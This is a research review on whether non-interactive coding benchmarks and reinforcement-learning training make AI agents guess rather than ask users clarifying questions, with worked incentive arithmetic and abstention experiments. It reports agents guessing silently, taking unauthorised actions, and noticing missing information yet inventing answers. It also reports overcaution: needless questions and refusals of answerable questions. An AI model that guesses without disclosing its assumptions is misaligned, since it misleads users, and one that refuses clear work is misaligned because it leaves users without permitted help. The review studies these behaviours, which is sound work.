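# Do Non-Interactive Benchmarks Make Deployed AI Agents Less Likely to Ask?

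## What non-interactive benchmarks are, and the two claims about their effect

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools, for example to edit files or run commands. Software engineering is the main use so far, accounting for nearly half of the tool calls agents make through Anthropic's public programming interface, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Most prominent benchmarks are non-interactive, meaning that the agent gets a task and tools but has no real or simulated person to answer its questions. Agents in products usually do have a user who can answer. Some researchers think agents built to do well without a user keep guessing when one is available, while some developers say they train their agents to ask.

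A small bug shows the difference between the two settings. Suppose a parser crashes when it reaches a line it cannot read, and somebody files a report asking for it to return a fallback value instead. The report doesn't specify the value, which could be zero, an empty string or null, and other parts of the program may depend on the choice. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives a missing parser fallback value as an example of the gaps in its coding tasks; the other details here are illustrative.

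### The bug in a test

Most tests of this kind are modeled on *SWE-bench*. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They kept 2,294, each of which resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass.

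The model gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It produces an edit. A script then applies the edit and runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, along with a median of 51 others that check whether existing functions still work. If every test passes, the task counts as resolved, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The agent never sees the tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

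If the parser bug were tested this way, with a hidden test checking for the null value the maintainer chose, an agent that guessed null would pass and one that guessed an empty string would fail. An agent that asked which value to use would get no reply, and it would also fail unless it went on to guess. The score cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge, which is Trinh and colleagues' main complaint about such tests.

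Real tasks in the original set had this defect. One issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that the code ignored a setting. The hidden test passed only if the code gave a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI treated such cases as errors in the benchmark. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, and they flagged 38.3% for underspecified problem statements. After dropping these and other faulty tasks, OpenAI published a set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

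That clean-up made the test fairer, but it also removed most of the tasks on which asking a question would have been sensible. Some such tasks remain in the format. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the successor SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken, some because the prompt omitted requirements that the hidden tests enforced. OpenAI attributes this to the original issues having been written by people for other people, often with a long exchange between maintainers and contributors to follow. So the format contains some tasks where the agent can only guess and many where it has no need to ask, and asking doesn't help on either kind.

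*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, describes descendants spreading rapidly: versions for Java and other languages, versions with images, and FEA-Bench, which tests new features instead of repairs. These changed the tasks but still gave agents nobody to question. Interactive benchmarks also exist, and recent ones are catching up with current models. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), for instance, coding agents question a simulated client about incomplete requirements before they build the software.

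### The bug in a product

In a product, the same model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and permissions. The harness may include a way to ask. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a dedicated tool for asking the user questions, and its rivals Codex and Cursor have interactive modes, as Trinh and colleagues point out. The agent can therefore ask the user for the fallback value, which takes a few seconds of the user's time. Or it can pick a value and carry on, in which case the user learns of the choice only on reading the code or when something else breaks, if at all.

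A clarifying question is a question to the user, before or during the work, about what the user wants, such as "Which value do you want?" An underspecified task, like the bug report, is one whose instructions leave out something the agent needs and cannot find out for itself. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, in which the missing information would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. It also compares working with and without a user to ask, by running the same SWE-bench issue in three forms: in full with nobody to ask, shortened with nobody to ask, and shortened with a simulated user, a language model that has the full issue and answers from it.

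An agent should ask only about what it cannot find out for itself. If every other parser in the project returns null on failure, a competent programmer follows that convention without asking. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 records of people working with coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. But the agent could have inferred from the project itself 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. Asking about all of them would have wasted the user's time on about half, so a study that counts every missing detail as a missed question will overstate how often agents should ask.

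The usual measure is the ask rate, the share of tasks in which the agent asks the user at least one question. This measure is crude because an agent can raise it by asking unnecessary questions. It becomes informative when researchers compare the rate on tasks that need a question with the rate on tasks that do not.

### Asking what the user wants, asking permission, and stopping

Discussions of cautious agents often treat three behaviours with different causes as one. A clarifying question is about the content of the work. A request for permission is about whether the agent may take a step it has already chosen, such as running a command. Stopping when told means complying with a user's interruption.

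Permission requests often come from the harness rather than from anything the model learned. By default, Claude Code users approve each action manually, and Anthropic reports that experienced users increasingly switch to automatic approval. A user might click through thirty approvals for the parser fix without the agent asking which value to return. Another user might approve everything in advance, which wouldn't specify the value either. When Anthropic tallies why Claude Code stops work, it separates clarifying a vague request from seeking approval, and it treats interruptions by the user as a different kind of event.

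Clarifying questions and permission requests overlap when a vague instruction leads to an action that nobody authorised. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless but incomplete instructions for operating software infrastructure, and concluded that the missing detail mainly makes agents guess rather than fail. On a live server, a wrong guess can be an out-of-scope action, one the user neither asked for nor authorised, and either a clarifying question or a permission request might have prevented it. A permission rule in the product can block that action without making the model any less likely to guess. The dispute over benchmarks is about clarifying questions, so evidence on permissions or interruptions is only indirectly relevant.

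### Four links from a test to a product

A test format does not by itself change what an agent does on somebody's computer. For the format to have that effect, four things have to hold:

1. Developers aim at the benchmark score.
2. They build training tasks in the same format.
3. Training on those tasks changes the model's habits, including how readily it asks.
4. The changed habits survive later training and the product's own instructions.

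There is decent public evidence that developers care about the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as a standard metric in releases of leading models. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in that post because tests rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the answers in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then retracted that recommendation after an audit. A benchmark can therefore fall out of use quickly while its replacement keeps the same format. Reporting a score is not the same as using it to guide training, but OpenAI also warns that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities, which suggests that the results reach the people who decide what to train.

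The documents are more explicit about the training tasks. The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a test suite, scores each attempt and the developer adjusts the model towards attempts that score well. In Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), each episode consists of resolving one issue "from benchmarks such as SWE-bench". Each training batch holds 16 tasks with 64 attempts at each, and compilation and test results supply the reward without human labelling. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), the Qwen developers use the pass-or-fail output of an evaluation script directly as the reward. They applied their method to the flagship model Qwen3-Max-Thinking and reported a score of 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, so the same paper contains the aim, the training format and the benchmark used to measure the result. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000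 training environments in nine programming languages, which its developers built from pairs of issues and code changes.

Some of these set-ups give the agent no way to ask a question. The training agent in the research paper *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) has five tools: view a file, edit a file, run a command, run the tests, and submit the patch. Its instructions require exactly one tool call per turn, and none of the tools lets it ask a question such as "Which value do you want?"

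The effect of such training on the model's habits is less clear and depends on the tasks. If the pool held many bugs like the parser's, training would reward guessing, because some of the 64 attempts would hit on the right value and the model would shift towards them. Developers try to keep such tasks out, however. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training pool assembled partly from open collections of repository tasks, with checks that require tests to agree with the stated requirements and accept equivalent correct solutions. On a pool that meets those requirements, the model gets long practice at not asking when it is right not to ask. It may or may not carry that habit into situations where it should ask. Finding out requires measuring the ask rate before and after training, because a rise in benchmark score would not show whether the habit had spread.

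The last link is the most open to doubt. In a post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and stresses that behaviour depends on all four. Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly than usual, to cover instructions and guardrails but not tools. Later training could undo a habit of guessing, and perhaps one sentence in the product's instructions could too.

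### The two claims

The carry-over claim is that habits rewarded by non-interactive benchmarks and training persist in products where a user could answer questions. Trinh and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, come close to this claim in their introduction, where they write that current benchmarks "reward confident autonomy". They describe a feedback loop in which high scores encourage deployment, which then exposes failures that the benchmarks never tested. That loop involves decisions to release a product rather than training. They bring up training in their conclusion, where they call each model family's pattern of failure "baked in by training". They did find that released models handle missing information poorly, but comparing released models cannot show which part of training is responsible, so the phrase is an interpretation.

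In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) focus on training. They say most work on agents has optimised success on isolated tasks and neglected interaction with people, and that the resulting agents miss chances to clarify vague requests. They add that existing datasets use deliberately precise, self-contained prompts, whereas real requests are often vague. This too is a premise rather than a finding. Their experiment trains a model with a simulated user to show that a different reward produces better questions.

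The opposing claim, the separate-training claim, is that developers separately train and prompt agents to ask questions, so benchmark format does not determine how products behave. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, states the first part most clearly when it writes that "we train Claude to ask clarifying questions when facing ambiguous tasks". In its post on trustworthy agents, the company explains that it constructs ambiguous training scenarios and reinforces pausing over assuming. The second part, that benchmark format does not determine product behaviour, is an inference. Anthropic does not say how much of this training Claude receives relative to automatically scored coding tasks, or whether the two conflict. It is also describing its own product, though it concedes that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

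The two claims lead to different expectations. If habits carry over, training a model on tasks without a user should lower its ask rate on underspecified tasks, and part of that drop should remain after the developer's later training, even in a product with a working way to ask. An instruction that invites questions should reverse only some of the drop. If separate training governs what users see, benchmark score and ask rate should be only loosely connected, and both could rise from one model version to the next. Adding ambiguous scenarios to training should raise the ask rate on tasks that need a question and barely change the benchmark score. The same model might also never ask in a test yet ask readily in a product whose harness indicates that a user is present.

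Much of what an observer can see in a product is consistent with either claim. If an agent asks often, its developer may have trained it heavily to ask because the coding tasks had made it less likely to. If an agent seldom asks, it may have learned that from benchmarks, its product instructions may discourage questions, or its developer may not have trained it to ask. Both claims could also be partly true. Training without a user could make a model more likely to guess while separate training cancels most of that effect, and the balance could differ between companies. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to vary one kind of training while holding the other fixed, then count the questions the agent asks.

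## When the incentive argument holds and when it fails

One part of the carry-over claim, that scoring only finished work rewards guessing over asking, can be checked with simple arithmetic. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call this incentive "compliance bias". They argue that under most current scoring, guessing has a "weakly better" expected value than asking, meaning at least as good and sometimes better. There is a parallel argument that right-or-wrong grading of question answering rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. How much an agent gains by guessing instead of asking depends on what happens when it asks a question during training, and whether it still favors guessing with users depends on what else the model trains on.

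### The decision rule

An agent should ask when

*(chance of success after an answer × value of success) − cost of asking > chance of success by guessing × value of success*

A question is worth asking when the improvement in the chance of success, times the value of success, exceeds the burden of asking. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that applies it. The agent estimates how much the answer to each candidate question would improve its final choice, subtracts a fixed amount for the burden of asking, and acts once no question has a positive result. Whether to ask depends on the stakes as well as the doubt. In their tests, a correct medical diagnosis is worth ten times as much as a correct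 answer in an animal-guessing game, so a doubt too small to justify a question about the animal can justify one about the disease.

Returning to the parser bug with invented numbers, suppose four fallback values are equally likely, the rest of the fix is easy, and success is worth 1. Guessing is then worth 0.25. An answer from the user raises the chance of success to 0.90, allowing for unclear or mistaken answers, and the interruption subtracts 0.05. Asking is therefore worth 0.85, more than three times as much as guessing.

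*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised agents, proves a version of the rule for yes-or-no choices. The agent should ask when its chance of error without asking exceeds the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answer. In the parser example, the chance of error is 0.75 and the sum is 0.15, so the agent should ask. The proof assumes that the answer is equally likely to be wrong whether the correct choice is yes or no. *CAPTURE* presents the result as showing what asking can achieve, not how accurate real answers are.

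Asking easily beats guessing in this comparison because a user answers. Without a user, guessing is still worth 0.25, but asking is worth less. The penalty for asking is the user's time in a product, whereas in training it is whatever the scoring deducts, which may be only a lost turn.

### What a question earns when nobody answers

In some training software, asking a question in plain text ends the attempt. Prime Intellect's *Environments*, the guide to an open library for reinforcement learning, describes a loop that runs until the model replies without calling a tool or reaches the turn limit. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes much the same loop. An agent that writes "Which value do you want?" as plain text before editing the code scores 0, because the attempt ends with the bug unfixed.

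Group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method, shows how such a score trains a model to stop asking. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation. The model makes a group of attempts at one task. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the model tries the parser bug 64 times, asks in 8 attempts and guesses in 56, and 14 of the guesses are right. The average score is 0.22. Each right guess gets an advantage of +1.89, while each wrong guess and each question gets −0.53. The average advantage across all 56 guesses is +0.08, so over many such tasks the model learns to guess more and ask less.

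The pressure not to ask depends on how often a guess works. If the right value were one of thousands, all 64 attempts would probably fail. Every score would then equal the average, and the model would learn nothing from the task. Trinh and colleagues deliberately came close to this by accepting only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking. Such gaps would discourage questions less than the parser bug does, because guesses rarely work.

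The timing of the question also matters, because ending the attempt does not undo work. An agent that sets the value to null and then asks "Is null right?" still gets its 0.25. This training therefore discourages questions asked before the work but has little effect on those asked after the agent has made its choice.

Other software replies to the question without answering it. *Evaluation Harness*, part of the documentation for the open-source coding agent OpenHands, gives a SWE-bench example in which the agent is told to continue as it thinks suitable whenever it sends a message instead of running a command. The reply also tells it, in capitals, never to ask for human help, and after repeated messages adds that the agent may give up. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a milder default. According to AISI's *ReAct Agent*, an agent that stops calling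 tools gets a message to proceed "using your best judgement".

A question here uses one turn, after which the agent can still guess, so asking is worth slightly less than 0.25, say 0.24. If the hidden tests supply the only reward and turns are plentiful, there is no pressure against asking. Under a tight turn limit, asking reduces the expected reward more. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point to WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, where an agent that uses extra turns to check risks hitting the step limit and getting no credit. A single setting can also make the penalty severe. If an evaluator using Inspect disables the tool for submitting an answer, a turn without a tool call ends the run by default, and the value of an early question falls from 0.24 to 0.

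The OpenHands and Inspect pages describe evaluation, although a developer could train a model in the same loops. The OpenHands prohibition on asking might even limit the harm, because a model trained with it could learn to obey an instruction that most products don't give.

In some set-ups, such as the one in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, the agent has no way to ask questions. No attempt can then score low for containing a question, so training does not directly make asking less likely. The same is true of a model that could ask but never does, because reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model tries. Whoever designs the set-up chooses whether to include a way to ask. For example, UK AISI's *Standard Tools* lists tools in Inspect that let a model ask a user questions.

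### Training that sometimes includes a user

Developers can mix tasks that have a simulated user with tasks that do not. Suppose somebody answers in a share *m* of attempts, and the model cannot tell which. If an unanswered question ends the attempt, asking scores 0.85 when somebody answers and zero otherwise. Asking is then better than not asking only when 0.85*m* exceeds 0.25, which requires *m* to be above about 0.29.

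That threshold falls sharply if the penalty for an unanswered question is only 0.01. In the figures below, an answered question is still worth 0.85, and only the chance that a guess succeeds varies.

| Chance that a guess succeeds | Share of attempts that need a user, if an unanswered question ends the attempt | Share that need a user, if an unanswered question costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 1% |
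| 25% | 29% | 2% |
| 50% | 59% | 3% |

So a developer could remove most of the incentive not to ask by changing how the training loop handles a message without a tool call, before adding any simulated users.

The threshold disappears if the model can tell the two settings apart, for example by a tool for asking or a line in the instructions that mentions a user. The model can then learn to ask whenever a user is present, whatever share of attempts include one, provided it meets enough of those attempts to learn from. Carry-over to a product therefore depends on whether the model distinguishes the two settings and how it generalises from them. A coding product has the same file and command tools as training without a user, but it may also have the question tool used in training with a user. Arithmetic cannot show which similarity will matter more.

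There is some evidence that habits spread beyond the setting that rewarded them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an agent trained on tasks with simulated users who did not always give all the information at the start. Some of the tasks explicitly required follow-up questions. After this training, the developers noticed the agent asking unnecessary questions in other conversations.

*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes something similar for tool use. After training in an environment that alternated between calls and results, a model usually made one call at a time, even where a benchmark expected several at once. Given another turn, it supplied the missing call in 95 of 96 examined cases, so its habit had changed but it could still make the calls. The model also scored 26.90 points higher than a sibling on an interactive telecom benchmark and 10.60 points lower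 on SWE-bench Verified. The paper suggests that turn structure explains the difference, though comparing two sibling models cannot establish that by itself. Neither case involves a model losing the habit of asking, but both suggest that habits learned in one setting can carry over to another.

### Tasks with nothing to ask about

The argument so far depends on tasks like the parser bug, which developers try to keep out of their training pools. Training on many fully specified tasks could still make questions rarer, because the model may learn that asking is seldom useful.

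Suppose a user is always available, a share *q* of tasks has a gap like the parser's, and the model cannot tell which tasks those are. Asking loses 0.05 on a complete task, where the model succeeds anyway, and gains 0.60 on a task with a gap. Asking every time therefore beats never asking when 0.60*q* exceeds 0.05(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above about 0.08. If fewer than about 8% of the tasks in a pool have a gap, adding a simulated user would still leave never asking as the better of the two policies.

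The records that Liu and colleagues examined showed that real requests have gaps more often than those in a clean pool. A model that asked questions in a product only as often as the clean pool required would therefore probably ask too few.

This mechanism fails if the model can recognise when a task is missing information, since it can then ask about only the few incomplete tasks. A pool of complete tasks gives it no practice at recognising gaps. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning-trained models were worse at abstention (declining to answer or saying that information is missing) than their instruction-tuned counterparts. This is consistent with the concern, but it doesn't show that complete tasks caused the difference.

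### Objections and replies

The 0.90 in the example holds only if the agent asks a well-aimed question and gets a sound answer. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, found problems with both. Of the 609 questions agents asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were not about a requirement at all. About 9% of the simulated user's answers conflicted with the task, and runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the other runs. In comparisons within the same task, four models did better when they asked a question and five did worse.

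If only 24% of questions about the parser asked for the missing information, and the others left the agent guessing, asking would be worth about 0.36 instead of 0.85. That is still better than guessing, but if an unanswered question ends the attempt, asking would be better only when more than 70% of attempts have a user. The best reply is that the questions may miss because the model lacks practice. A model that trains without users gets no feedback on its questions, so they may stay too poor to be worth asking. The answers were also part of the problem in this benchmark, since 78% of them added details absent from the task.

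A more serious objection is that users of most products can look at the result of a guess and ask for a change. In the parser example, guessing and then fixing mistakes beats asking as long as the penalty for a correction is less than 0.10, twice the penalty for a question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* with an agent that calculates the value of asking before it decides. When a simulated user could easily correct its answers, the agent often calculated that asking was no better than acting and waiting for the correction. A low ask rate in a product is therefore not proof of a bad habit. But the user has to notice the mistake, and a wrong fallback value can stay in the code for months. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also stress that agents tend not to record their assumptions. And nobody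 can correct a deleted record or a sent message afterwards.

One could also blame the scoring rather than the missing user. In work that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite, Kapoor and colleagues observed that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card. If graders instead deducted points for wrong results, a guess with a 25% chance of success would have a negative expected score whenever the penalty exceeded a third of the value of success. Asking a question would then score better, even if it went unanswered and ended the attempt. This is a real alternative to adding users, but the same penalty would push the model to give up on fully specified but difficult tasks where it estimates its chance of success at less than 25%, and developers want it to keep trying those.

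The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that a capable model will work out when to ask regardless of what its training rewarded. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents generally asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. *DelegationBench* (2026) used 156 synthetic scenarios to compare what models say about a proposed action with what they do when they act themselves. Every model stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging, so a model can recognise when it should ask and still go ahead.

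Software around the model may help when the model's own reasoning does not. On household planning tasks, the agent built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, with roughly a fifth as many questions. The agent needed no extra training, which supports the view that a product can correct a habit the model learned in training.

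Tasks without a user may not be the only source of the habit. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that human raters tend to prefer confident, finished responses, and that completion rates and turn counts make an agent look worse when it asks, even if the question was warranted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how its developers tried to stop needless questions by adding penalties from two automatic graders. One penalized unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and the other penalized withholding content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. Questions became less frequent, as intended. Separate conversational training can thus discourage questions as well as encourage them, so it may contribute to the reluctance to ask that it is supposed to correct.

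## Training experiments with no user to ask

Several experiments test whether training without a user changes a model's behavior, but they use exam-style questions instead of agent tasks, and they count abstentions instead of questions to a user. Researchers give the model a problem with missing information, then record how often it points out the omission and how often it makes the information up.

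### When only right answers score

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Two of the four had already been trained to follow instructions. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A correct answer scored 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" scored 0. As with the parser bug, guessing therefore sometimes scored higher than admitting ignorance, and never lower.

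The researchers made unanswerable problems by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter solvable ones, for example by deleting a condition or making a number vague. In one problem, consecutive whole numbers are written on a blackboard, somebody erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The solver has to find the erased number, but the problem no longer says where the numbers start. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. When the same model was instead trained partly on unanswerable problems, it worked out that many combinations fit the average and declined to answer.

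After training on solvable problems alone, the models almost never declined to answer. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 30% to declining 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or less. Shi and colleagues report that the rate of declining fell by more than 80% in some cases. This is a relative fall, and the starting rates were low. Before training, no model declined more than about 20% of unanswerable questions on average across three test sets, even though the models were invited to decline. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same training would remove a stronger habit of declining as easily.

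Refusals also fell on questions unrelated to the training, which consisted entirely of maths. One test set contained factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and three of the four models ended up refusing fewer than 10% of them. For the carry-over claim, the fall on unrelated questions matters more than the size of the drop.

### Which stage of training lowers abstention

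In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on 20 models, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In their opening example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without saying what the dog weighs. They count a request for clarification as abstention, so a model that asked for the weight would pass. A second language model judged the responses and matched human labels 88% of the time.

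That study makes two comparisons between a reasoning model and the model it was built from. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, and its DeepSeek R1 version on 46%. For Qwen2.5 32B and its reasoning version, s1.1, the figures were 71% and 43%. The average drop was 24 percentage points. The reasoning training did improve accuracy on answerable questions, by three points in the first pair and five in the second.

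These are big drops in fairly large models, but they don't isolate the effect of reward. Both reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions from a stronger model, and neither went through reinforcement learning at that step. They may have copied a habit of answering that the stronger model had learned from reward, or the worked solutions may have included few problems without an answer. The test procedure may also have contributed. Kirichenko and colleagues inserted the words "Final Answer:" after s1.1's reasoning, which could have made it harder for the model to say that there was no answer.

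Tülu 3, a series of open models, allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first stage trains the model to imitate example responses, and the second shifts it towards responses that raters prefer. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on maths and on instructions where a program can check whether the model followed them.

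| Copy of the model | 8B: abstains when it should | 8B: correct answers | 70B: abstains when it should | 70B: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of the stages | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After imitating examples | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After verifiable rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

The training stage identified as the cause in the carry-over claim lowered scores by two points in the small model and one in the large. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a surprising degradation. Its direction fits the incentive argument, but it is far smaller than 24 points. The same stage raised accuracy by at most one point, so the training was light. A developer that trains much more heavily at this stage might see a larger loss, but we cannot tell from the Tülu copies how much larger.

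The averages obscure a result that matters more for agents, on questions whose context lacked a needed detail. These are the benchmark's closest equivalent to an underspecified task. Tülu's training as a whole made abstention worse on them, and the sharp drop came in the first stage, when the model was imitating examples and nothing was scoring its answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included few questions of this kind. If so, training on complete tasks can weaken the habit even without a benchmark-style reward, which is consistent with the incentive argument.

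Giving a model more room to reason did not help it abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues capped s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments). As the cap rose, accuracy went up, but abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. The DeepSeek model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the reasoning models they examined identified that information was missing within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, then carried on anyway, often estimating the missing number and calculating with it. So these models can often spot the gap but fail to stop there. That failure looks more like a habit than a missing skill, which would also explain why fairly little training can change it.

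### Preventing the loss

Shi and colleagues repeated their training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which "I don't know" scored 1 and anything else scored 0. Qwen2.5-7B then declined 81% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 1% without this data, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 79%, up from zero. The effect again spread beyond maths, with the same two models declining 94% and 70% of unanswerable factual questions. Replacing only 1% of the problems had little effect. The smallest model declined just 4% of the word problems at a 10% share, and needed a share of about 30% to respond more strongly.

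Accuracy fell by zero to five points on primary-school problems and by three to ten points on 40 harder competition problems. It fell further when the share of unanswerable problems was larger. At a 50% share, average accuracy on answerable problems dropped from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

The recovery is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, on the factual questions, Shi and colleagues measured refusals only where refusing was right. A model that declines 94% of unanswerable questions might be good at recognising them, or it might now decline many factual questions of any sort, and we can't tell which from these numbers. Second, the scoring recognised a refusal only by the exact phrase "I don't know". A model that replied to the blackboard problem with "Which number does the list start from?" would have scored 0, the same as one that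 invented an answer. So the remedy rewarded declining but not asking a clarifying question.

The models in this experiment saw unanswerable problems throughout their training, so the habit never had a chance to disappear. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether later training can restore the habit once it is lost. Under the separate-training claim, a developer might well train heavily on coding tasks first and teach the model to ask later. Testing that would require starting with a model that already answers too readily.

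### Repairing a model that already guesses

Tsvilodub and colleagues did start from such models. They took four released reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on a mix in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. They compared three ways of scoring. The plainest gave credit only for the right final response, counting abstention as right on an unanswerable question. The second deducted points for length. The third, their own proposal, deducted points for reasoning that continued after the model had noticed the gap:

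*score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the final response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n*

Here *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning and *k* is the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model first mentions in sentence 10 that the starting number is missing, then abstains at sentence 40. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375, or about 0.63. If it abstains at sentence 12 instead, it scores about 0.92. If it invents an answer at sentence 40, it scores about 0.13. There is no deduction when the reasoning never mentions missing information.

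All three methods raised abstention. The average gain from the paper's own method is listed as 14.7% in the abstract and 0.175 in the results, so it was roughly 15 to 18 points. That method also shortened the reasoning by 44% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about three points, compared with nine for the plain length penalty.

The simplest method, which scores only the final result, is the most relevant to the dispute over benchmarks. On most of the AbstentionBench questions (those that were neither subjective nor based on a false premise), it raised correct abstention in the 4-billion-parameter models from 69% to 85%, compared with 77% for the new method. Accuracy on answerable questions of the same kind fell from 72% to 69%, while the new method kept it at 72%. Scoring only the final result had nearly eliminated abstention in the maths experiment. The main difference is that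 "this cannot be answered" was now the correct result for some tasks. This points to the choice of tasks as the cause of the earlier drop, and suggests that automatic scoring would not reduce abstention if enough of the tasks lacked necessary information.

In both training and testing, every question came with a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop as soon as the model noticed this. With that warning, the Qwen model already abstained correctly 79% of the time before further training, and the new method raised this only to 83% on held-out questions from the same collection. The trained model also declined 18% of the questions it should have answered. A coding agent that stopped on 18% of clear requests would annoy its users, though a training pool with fewer than 60% unanswerable questions might reduce this problem.

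### Teaching the model to say what is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline when a question lacks necessary information and to say what is missing. A bare "I don't know" is little help to a user who could have supplied that information. One example defines *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. The model fails if it makes up a value for *y*, or if it declines but gives an irrelevant reason. To pass, it has to say that *y* is undefined, which is close to asking the user what *y* is.

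The training had two stages. The model first imitated 4,600 worked examples, roughly half of them unanswerable. Reinforcement learning followed, with about 30% unanswerable problems. On those, declining earned 0.3, and a further 0.7 depended on whether a small checking model judged that the explanation matched a reference. Declining an answerable problem cost a point. (Responses in the required format earned one more point on either kind of problem.)

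Before training, the model declined 9% of the unanswerable questions in the main test and 19% of the answerable ones, so a refusal was no sign that a question was unanswerable. After training, it declined 68% of the unanswerable questions and 20% of the answerable ones. It correctly named what was missing in 55% of the unanswerable cases, up from under 1%, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 did so in 47%. When trained without the penalty for needless refusals, the model declined 82% of unanswerable questions but also 36% of answerable ones, and its accuracy on the answerable ones dropped from 57% to 46%.

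Liang and colleagues also trained a version without the unanswerable data. It declined only 4% of unanswerable questions and got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, ten points more than the full model. The incentive argument could therefore matter in practice, because a developer who compared the two versions on a benchmark of answerable questions would pick the one that almost never declines, and would have no reason to think anything was wrong with it.

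The paper leaves unclear whether the version without unanswerable data still went through the first stage with its usual examples, and what else this result shows depends on that. The first stage alone produced a model that declined 52% of unanswerable questions. If the version without unanswerable data had that same first stage, then reinforcement learning on answerable problems cut the rate from 52% to 4%, which would be bad news for any developer who teaches a model to ask and then trains it on complete coding tasks. If the unanswerable examples were missing from both stages, the model never learned to decline, and the result is little evidence about whether behavior taught separately survives later training. Running both versions and reporting them side by side would take little extra work.

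### What instructions can do

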